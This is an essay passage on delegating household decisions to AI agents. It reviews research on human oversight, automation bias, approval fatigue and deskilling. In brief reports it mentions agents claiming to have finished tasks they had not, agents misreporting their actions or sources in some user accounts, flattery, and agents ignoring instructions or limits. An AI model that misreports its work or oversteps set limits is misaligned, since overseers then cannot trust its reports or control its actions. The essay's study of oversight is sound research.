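Tracing is supposed to ensure that someone can answer for what a machine does. In practice, institutions may blame the nearest person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Some Chinese providers' contracts do the same to ordinary users by treating everything an agent does as the user's own act.

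A defender of tracing can say that this misuses the idea, because the person who is blamed must also understand the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an engineering guide, applies the idea to software teams. A role should carry responsibility only if it also carries the ability and authority to control the outcome, and an organisation that keeps someone nominally responsible without control "preserves the gap by design". The principle is sound, but a company's lawyers have a strong incentive to ignore it, since blaming a customer who ticked a box costs less than having an engineer explain what happened.

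Baum and colleagues instead separate answering for something from being to blame for it, a view they call "strict moral answerability". Suppose water from Ruth's kitchen ruins the house next door, and her policy doesn't cover it. Her neighbour is entitled to ask her why, even if she did nothing wrong, because she chose to delegate and could have taken precautions. She might justify herself by showing that the policy was reasonable. Or she might admit that the cover was inadequate but offer an excuse, for example that she had asked for this cover and the agent reported buying it. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. Ruth is to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

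The company must then answer too, because its software failed to carry out her instructions. Baum and colleagues argue that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided, so the company's responsibility doesn't reduce Ruth's. This avoids both a responsibility gap and scapegoating. It also matches how people treat one another, since a decent neighbour would explain herself without waiting for proof that she was at fault.

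But explaining the damage doesn't repair the wall, and Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay for it. Their argument also depends on the person having had a real chance to take precautions. They think people shouldn't deploy a product that offers no way to set limits or inspect results. That is reasonable advice for a research leader or for Ruth, but Arthur would struggle to follow it, so he seems less answerable for his agent than his daughter is for hers.

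### A power that nobody uses

A sceptic may doubt that Ruth has any real control, because all five conditions describe things she could do but has never done.

A power can have an effect even if its holder never uses it, because other people respond to it. A client who has never sacked her solicitor may still get better work because she could, and the company behind Ruth's agent knows that customers can leave. But the threat works only if customers would notice bad service and leave because of it.

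Nozick's test can also be applied to Ruth instead of her agent. Suppose she is right in believing that her home insurance is fine. Like the woman who turned off the tennis, she would believe this even if it were false, at least until a flood exposed the problem. A customer who leaves the undo button alone for a year is in control if she does so because nothing has gone wrong, but not if she does so because she couldn't have noticed a problem.

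Ruth could move from the second position to the first fairly easily. She might have a broker look over the policy once a year, or ask the insurer to write to her directly whenever the excess changes, so that she doesn't rely on the agent to tell her. Baum and colleagues would also want regular inspections, with a revised agenda each time. They concede that this takes time and attention that an unsupported person won't have, and that agendas and logs can turn into "oversight theatre", where every document is in order but nobody is in control.

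Researchers have started to check this in cars. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares drivers' own sense of control in partly automated vehicles with measurements of their behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports interviews that applied tracking and tracing to 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, and suggests asking the people around a software agent when they believe it needs human approval. Anyone could ask Ruth that question and compare her answer with the log. If she says that the agent always asks before changing insurer, but the log shows that it changed insurer in October without asking, then she hasn't been choosing to let its decisions stand, because she didn't know there was one to reverse.

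## Do people actually check what they have delegated?

Ruth has never opened her agent's log. Suppose she starts reading a random 5 per cent of its decisions each month. The agent makes 300 decisions a month, and suppose 2 per cent of them, or six, are mistakes, meaning that she would reverse them if she understood them. The 15 entries she reads contain 0.3 mistakes on average. If she spots 80 per cent of those, she catches 0.24 a month, or about one every four months, while the agent makes 24 in the same period.

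These rates are invented, but they show that spot checks are better for judging the agent than for correcting it. If she found one mistake in 60 entries, she would estimate about five a month, which is close to the true rate. But the sample is so small that she has a 38 per cent chance of finding no mistakes in four months, and she might then decide that the agent is flawless and stop looking.

Reading the whole log would take Ruth ten hours at two minutes an entry, and she would catch 4.8 mistakes. Either way, each mistake she catches takes a little over two hours, or about £31 at the £15 an hour she puts on her time. Few mistakes about rice cost that much, so she is right to leave most of the log unread, but a mistake about the insurance could cost more.

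The most optimistic number in this sum is the 80 per cent. In experiments, people who review a machine's work often catch far less.

### The ironies of automation

Engineers met this problem in factories and cockpits decades before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants that ran automatically but left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. She argued that automating a plant could add to the problems with its operators rather than solve them. Designers replaced people because they thought people were unreliable, then gave people the tasks that the designers hadn't managed to automate. They also installed a computer because it did the job better than the operator, then expected the operator to check it.

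Some of this checking was more than anyone could do. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even a keen observer can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a summary for safety practitioners, adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling it.

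Bainbridge also thought that automating the easy parts of a job could make the hard parts harder. Ruth no longer handles routine renewals, so she would see only the odd cases, without knowing what a normal excess looks like.

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what they called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads people to miss problems the machine hasn't flagged and to follow its bad recommendations. Ruth would make the first mistake if she assumed her cover was in order because the agent hadn't mentioned it, and the second if she approved a bad policy because the agent had picked it.

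Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the related failure to monitor a machine closely enough. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. This is a problem for Ruth, who got the agent so that she could attend to other things. Experts were prone to both complacency and automation bias, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. That is a problem for the EU's AI Act, which relies on overseers staying aware of automation bias.

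### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people check what a chatbot tells them, using seven short puzzles that each invite a particular wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10p. It costs 5p, which anyone can confirm in a few seconds by adding up the two prices.

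In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to give the right answer to a random selection of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 per cent of the time.

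That figure covers only people who chose to open the chat, who may have been the most inclined to trust it. Some of them would also have chosen the tempting wrong answer without help. Comparing the groups is more informative, because the assistant was assigned at random. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 against 65 for those working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

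Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", as distinct from using a tool such as a calculator for part of a task while continuing to think. Accepting the assistant's answer was reasonable if people assumed it was usually right, as most chatbots now are on puzzles like these. But few people in the experiment noticed when it was wrong, even though checking took seconds. They also had the answer in front of them, whereas Ruth's agent doesn't show her its answers.

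### Clicking yes

Much of the evidence on approval comes from programmers, because they were the first people to use AI agents heavily. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission for each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. By itself, this is weak evidence that users don't check, because most of the commands were presumably harmless.

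Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue". But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since even the fresh testers let through about five in six dangerous commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they may have been less careful than with their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts with an automated check. It reports that the check did much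 better than the testers.

Doctors also seem to tire of prompts, but they dismiss them, whereas the programmers let everything through. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became less likely to accept a computer's reminders as the number of reminders grew. In both cases, people had probably stopped reading the prompts.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that weak checking could make agents harder to check. Companies often train AI systems on signs of user approval. When a tired user approves something quickly, the company counts it as a success, and training then favours whatever won the approval, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim. The next user has even less reason to look closely. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and offers no evidence that the whole cycle has happened, but Ruth's case illustrates the risk. She has reversed no purchases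 since the spring, so if her agent's maker measured quality by how rarely customers reverse a purchase, it would count her among its most satisfied customers.

### Mistakes that don't show

Ruth can only catch mistakes she can see. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 users and found that the more serious a failure seemed, the harder it tended to seem to notice (a correlation of −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The users were giving opinions about described failures, and they may have considered a failure serious partly because it was hidden. Still, if the pattern holds in practice, Ruth's catch rate will be below 80 per cent for the most serious mistakes.

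Memory is a poor substitute for checking. When the researchers asked the 73 participants at the start of the survey to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure. Participants recognised many more failures once they saw examples. Thirteen of the 16 who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A user's report that their agent hasn't made any mistakes is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't.

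The log may also be wrong. Mittal and colleagues extracted 6,623 accounts of failures from Reddit posts, and in about 17 per cent the agent had misreported something, such as its actions, tools or sources. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it reported updating. People post about striking cases, so the share is a poor guide to how often agents do this. Still, these cases show that reading the log is not enough to check what an agent did.

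Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to deal with it or just got used to it.

### The person who signs it off

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Requiring oversight therefore leaves the system's faults in place.

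Green also thought that these rules, which are meant to protect the public, could make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, and the supplier can do the same. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame for a fault he had little chance of spotting.

Eric Loomis appealed against his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept its method secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It allowed judges to consider such scores, with written warnings about their limits, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. The court accepted the secret score because the judge kept discretion over the sentence, but a judge may find it hard to know how much a score has influenced him.

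Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The agency's plans would then need democratic approval. He was writing about people who have no say in whether an agency uses an algorithm on them, whereas Ruth chose her agent. But the company that makes her agent has a similar defence, because if the agent picks a bad policy, the company can answer that she was free to reverse it. The strength of that defence depends on whether customers do reverse bad choices.

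Green's critics can reply that clicking yes or no at the end of a process is only one way to supervise a machine, and a poor one. Their best evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined how people use Claude Code as they gain experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user stops it.)

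Anthropic concludes that these users stopped vetting each step and instead watched the work, stepping in when something needed correcting. In its view, a supervisor needs to be able to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

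This is a good argument against compulsory clicking. It is weaker evidence that selective supervision works, because Anthropic counted how often people interrupted, not how many mistakes they missed. Only about a third of interruptions supplied corrections or missing technical context, and another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, since a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Ruth can't test an insurance policy that way, and she can't interrupt an agent she isn't watching.

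Green and Anthropic both want the law to require more than a click of approval, and both would ask whether the person can really intervene. Green wants evidence of that before anyone uses the system, whereas Anthropic thinks it is too early to prescribe particular forms of supervision.

### What helps

Researchers have tested a few remedies, mostly in short experiments with chatbots or simulated advisers. Money and feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 participants. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious.

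Even so, they solved only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent on a puzzle without it. They received the pay and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Ruth gets feedback on the rice at dinner, but she may wait years for feedback on the insurance.

Deliberate friction makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions on 199 people choosing low-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Depending on the version, people had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice, or ask to see it. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were shown an explanation alongside it. But they gave their lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking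 benefited more. A company that depends on subscriptions has little reason to sell the version its customers dislike. Ruth could still request friction in one area, for example by having the agent ask for the highest excess she could pay before it shows her any policies.

Checkpoints work badly when there is one at every step, as the planted commands showed. Fewer, larger checkpoints may work better. Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. This isn't a controlled comparison, because a plan offers more to disagree with and a rejection may only mean that the user wants a detail changed. But it suggests that people engage more when asked what they want than when asked to approve the next command.

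Suppose Ruth's agent stops only for the 15 decisions a month that matter most, such as switching to a new insurer or signing a contract she can't easily leave, and that one of the six mistakes is among them.

| How Ruth checks | Time a month | Mistakes caught a month |
|---|---|---|
| 15 random entries, spotting 80 per cent of mistakes | 30 minutes | 0.24 |
| All 300 entries, spotting 80 per cent | 10 hours | 4.8 |
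| All 300 entries, spotting 13.6 per cent, as the testers did | 10 hours | 0.8 |
| The 15 most important decisions, spotting 80 per cent | 30 minutes | 0.8 |

The last method catches as many mistakes as reading everything as attentively as a tester, in a twentieth of the time, and the mistakes it catches are the important ones. But it works only if she can describe in advance which decisions are important, which is hard when, as in the model by Greenwood and colleagues, cases that differ look alike to her. She might also spot fewer than 80 per cent of the mistakes. If she spotted 17 per cent, as the fresh testers did, she would catch one of these important mistakes every six months.

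A weekly summary would take less time to read than the log, but the evidence on summaries is not encouraging. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased misplaced trust, and a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents should supply direct evidence, such as screenshots or short replays, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's own account. They haven't tested whether people would look at this evidence.

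Limits set in advance, such as Ruth's £300 maximum on the excess, work even when nobody is paying attention, but people loosen them. By June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions, many broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. About 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command.

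People also tend to rely on instructions when a limit on what the agent can do would be safer. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants what they would do differently after a failure, those who had experienced one said most often that they would change their instructions. But agents that ignored explicit instructions were among the most common complaints on Reddit. If Ruth's agent once accepted a £1,000 excess against her wishes, blocking the payment is more reliable than telling the agent more firmly not to do it again.

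The last remedy is to test the person who does the checking. Airports use software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and alerts screeners who miss one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known mistakes in an agent's work in the same way, so that an employer can order a break or retraining when a supervisor misses them, but they warn that this is also a form of workplace surveillance. At home, the agent could add one imaginary purchase to the log each month and message Ruth if she hadn't queried it within a week. She would probably find this annoying, and the agent's maker has no obvious reason to offer it, because most customers would soon learn that they weren't checking.

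## Does delegating weaken the ability to decide?

The right to take back a delegated decision is of little use to someone who can no longer make it. Suppose a planted purchase catches Ruth out, and she is embarrassed enough to take her home insurance back from the agent. She can do that with one tap, but then she has to choose a policy, and she may have forgotten how.

Lawmakers have mostly taken the ability to decide for granted. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, objects that oversight rules like those in the EU's AI Act require a human without specifying what that person needs to be competent. This is a little unfair, since Article 26 requires organisations to appoint competent, trained overseers. But the Act doesn't explain how overseers can stay competent after years of watching a machine do the job. The paper recommends that hospitals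 schedule regular practice without AI, and that armed forces assess unaided performance as well as equipment when they measure readiness.

### Skill and values in one part of life

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines domain-specific autonomy, which is autonomy in one area, such as diagnosing patients or, in Ruth's case, insuring a house. Most philosophers of autonomy ask instead whether a person governs her life as a whole. Domain-specific autonomy requires both skilled competence (the ability to make informed judgements in that area) and authentic value-formation (the capacity to form values there that are really one's own). Ruth could run the rest of her life and still lack autonomy over her insurance.

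AI advice can reduce competence even before any skill has faded. People use familiar tools without thinking until something feels wrong. A damaged shovel handles differently, and a radiologist who sees that a patient isn't holding his breath will pause the scan. AI systems rarely give such signs, because a bad recommendation usually looks like a good one. As a result, users feel confident when they should stop and think.

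Competence can also decline over the years, as people forget how to do a task or never learn it. They may also lose confidence in judgement they still have, which makes them less likely to overrule the machine. Buijsman and colleagues call this loss of confidence "metacognitive deskilling". Among the studies they cite, auditors who had worked mainly with decision software did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues, and doctors who relied on AI became less confident in their own diagnoses.

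Damage to values is harder to notice. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant with a hidden slant. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards moved towards the slant. Only 30 per cent noticed the bias when it went against their view, and 10 per cent when it agreed with them. The same year, Vicente and Matute found that people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it.

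Buijsman and colleagues hold that a change in someone's values is her own only if she can become aware of it. Suppose Ruth used to pay more for an insurer that settled claims without a fight, and after years of the agent choosing cheap policies, she thinks only the price matters. She may be right to have changed her mind, but if she doesn't know that she has, she can't ask whether the change was an improvement. Buijsman and colleagues think such an unnoticed change is harder to repair than a lost skill, which people can sometimes recover just by no longer using the AI. They are guessing about the long term, though, since the experiments tested people only shortly after they had used the AI.

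### Doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021, on some days but not others. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

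The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

This study can't show that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for both. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and other trends over time as further possible explanations. It found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London was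 also cautious about blaming AI alone, in comments published in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most, found per examination hardly changed.

A larger and longer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

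| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. But this study can't settle the question of cause either. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so the trainees had many more months of practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven trainees did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

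Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may be temporary, and if Ruth cancelled her agent, she might be rusty for a while and then recover. But as long as she keeps the agent and only occasionally has to judge its work, she is in the position of the Polish doctors.

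### Learning with the answer to hand

The colonoscopy studies are mostly about keeping a skill. The evidence on whether AI stops people from acquiring one is better, because researchers have run controlled experiments. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to finish two tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

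The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the marks (the paper reports 17 per cent), and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of AI most needs. Programmers without the assistant typically met three errors while working, compared with one for those who had it, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned more by fixing them.

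Because the researchers assigned the assistant at random, this experiment can show cause and effect, at least for one unfamiliar library and a session of about an hour. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and so had no commercial reason to want this result.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the people who had the assistant and sorted most of them by how they used it.

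| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
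| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked for explanations learned far more, and they took only a few minutes longer than those who handed over everything. But the groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so this part of the study can't show that asking questions caused the higher scores. Those who asked may already have been more curious or more able.

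A school experiment gives better evidence for the same idea. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school pupils tutors built on GPT-4 for maths practice (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). According to *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper on training maths teachers, pupils with an unrestricted tutor did better in practice but worse afterwards, when they had to work without it. A version with limits designed to protect learning largely avoided the harm. Because the researchers, not the pupils, determined which kind of help was available, the difference is more likely to come from the tutor than from differences between the pupils.

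AI can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a test with 274 people, those who got maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, against under 2 per cent for those who got none. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI detection performed better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. That study looked back at only six doctors, so it can't show that training with AI caused the difference.

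In most of these cases, what people retained seems to depend on how much of the thinking they did. Ruth's agent does all of the thinking for her. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that complete whole tasks to harm learning more than the chat assistant they studied, but they haven't tested this.

### Conversations people rated highly

A person can keep all her skills and still make decisions that don't reflect what she cares about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

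Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly tell her that the land is only scrub, or subtly push her to rank the economy above wildlife, contrary to her own values. It could also draft a public comment that doesn't express her view, which she sends because she is short of time.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of a human's, which is a lenient test with only four steps.

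Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for such distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In a few cases the harm seemed to have happened. Some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think they missed many such cases, because people who regret something often don't go back and tell the chatbot.

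Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Their ratings fell below average when they seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgement or a script that wasn't their own. But people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they hadn't found out it was false. Only some users chose to give ratings, and they may not be typical. Still, the ratings suggest that being pleased with an AI's help is weak evidence that the help was good for one's judgement. This matters if people's use of AI follows the gains in agency they think they are getting, as Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*.

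Most of these users had asked Claude what to do or what to write, and Anthropic attributes the problem to "people voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude went along with it. The study can't show what the conversations caused, since it looked at each one separately and some people may already have held their false beliefs.

It is also hard to apply to Ruth. In Sharma and colleagues' scheme, a user who "outsources many decisions and actions across domains", as Ruth does, has severe potential for distorted action. But they rate help with low-stakes or technical tasks as harmless, and they don't regard deferring to others as disempowering in itself. Ruth's case would depend on whether the insurance policy reflects what she values. The study also covered only chats, in which people normally see the answer before they act on it.

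### Amplification or delegation

If ratings can't show whether people are becoming more capable or more dependent, their own abilities have to be tested. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes a way to do this. In cognitive amplification, a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, and the person's own ability holds steady or grows. The paper uses "cognitive delegation" more narrowly than the everyday sense of "delegation", to mean handing over one's reasoning in a way that erodes one's own performance.

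Let *Q*(H) be the person's score on some task alone, *Q*(A) the AI's score alone and *Q*(HA) their score together. The gain from working together is

*CAI\** = (*Q*(HA) − the higher of *Q*(H) and *Q*(A)) ÷ the higher of *Q*(H) and *Q*(A).

In their example, an engineer diagnoses 70 per cent of faults correctly, the AI 80 per cent and the two together 92 per cent. The gain is (0.92 − 0.80) ÷ 0.80 = 0.15, so the pair does 15 per cent better than the AI alone.

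They also propose a dependency ratio, *D* = *Q*(A) ÷ *Q*(HA). It is 0.87 here, which they interpret as a sign that the AI dominates. But whenever the AI is better than the person, *D* equals 1 ÷ (1 + *CAI\**), so it only repeats the first result in another form. It can't show whether an engineer is gradually forgetting how to do the job.

The "drift rate" measures how a person's ability to decide without AI changes over time. It is the change in their unaided score divided by the time between two tests taken with the AI switched off. Suppose Ruth scored 70 out of 100 at choosing insurance before she had the agent, and five years later she scored 50 without its help. Her drift rate would be (50 − 70) ÷ 5, or −4 points a year. A company could report this figure alongside its customers' savings, but companies have little reason to do so.

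Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only on simulated problem-solvers. They programmed the simulation so that working with AI teaches much less than working alone and unused skills fade, so its results are not evidence that either happens to people. The simulation did reveal a weakness in the drift rate. Simulated problem-solvers who delegated everything ended up with almost no skill, yet their drift rate in the final period was close to zero, probably because they had hardly any skill left to lose. A tester therefore needs to know how well people did before they started to delegate, and nobody tested Ruth in the spring.

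### Skills nobody misses

A falling score is a problem only if the skill was worth having. Few people can still navigate by the stars, but Sharma and colleagues don't consider people who use GPS disempowered. Guest would probably call this displacement, because the person has lost an ability. For Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill is disempowering only if people needed it to see their situation accurately, or to judge or act by their own values. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who can write less code unaided, but produces more with AI, may have lost nothing important.

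By that test, Ruth can safely forget the price of rice, but she still needs to recognise when to ring a broker about her insurance. Mill would object that judgement needs exercise, but none of these experiments tested whether practice at minor decisions helps with major ones.

AI also gives some people abilities they never had. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about 40 per cent of patients with the software, up from 32 per cent, and their patients benefited whether or not the doctors learned anything. Someone who reads English badly may never have been able to compare insurance policies, so he has no skill to lose when an agent explains them in his own language, and he gains a say in the decision.

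People can also arrange the work so that they keep practising. Buijsman and colleagues describe a breast cancer screening trial in which one radiologist and an AI read the scans independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the patient had further tests. The new arrangement detected cancer better and saved a lot of time, and the radiologist had as much practice as before. Ruth could do something similar once a year by choosing a policy herself before she looks at the agent's choice. It would take her an evening, and she would find out how well the agent chooses and whether she still chooses well herself.

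### Ruth in five years

If these findings carry over to households, Ruth will be somewhat worse at several things after five years with the agent. She won't know what food costs, though a few trips to the supermarket would fix that. She will lose less practice at choosing insurance, because she only ever chose a policy once a year. She is more likely to lose track of what a normal policy looks like, and to doubt her own judgement when it differs from the agent's. If the agent has also changed what she wants from a policy, she probably won't notice.

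The effect could be greater on people who never learned to decide for themselves. Ruth's sister Nell, if she buys her first house in that time, may insure it without finding out what an excess is. Ruth's seven-year-old will be twelve and won't have seen a parent compare prices. But Ruth might ask the agent why it prefers one insurer to another, as the best-performing programmers did, and end up knowing more than she does now.

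No study yet shows which of these will happen. Agents that run a household's shopping and bills have been in wide use for only a few months, and the research so far concerns doctors, programmers and pupils who used much more limited tools. The companies have detailed usage records, but Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that these show what people do with AI and not whether they could do it alone. Fan claims only that existing measurements can't determine whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests of ability, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their work.

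Researchers could give agents to a random half of 1,000 families, then ask all the families every year to choose an insurance policy unaided and explain what they wanted from it. The hard part would be keeping the other half from getting their own agents. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did the next time, despite stricter warnings.

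## Are there decisions people should not hand over, even willingly?

Suppose Ruth keeps all her skills by choosing a policy herself once a year, and her agent chooses as well as she does. Some people would still say that certain decisions are hers to make, and that she shouldn't give them away however much she wants to.

### What people want to keep

The main question in Wheeler and colleagues' survey of 45 tasks was how much of a task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. About 15 per cent of the answers were "the entire amount" and 16 per cent were "none", so most were somewhere in between, though these overall figures leave out some sharp differences.

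| Area | Average, from 0 (none) to 4 (all) | Wanted the AI to do everything | Wanted it to do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 10.0% | 31.8% |

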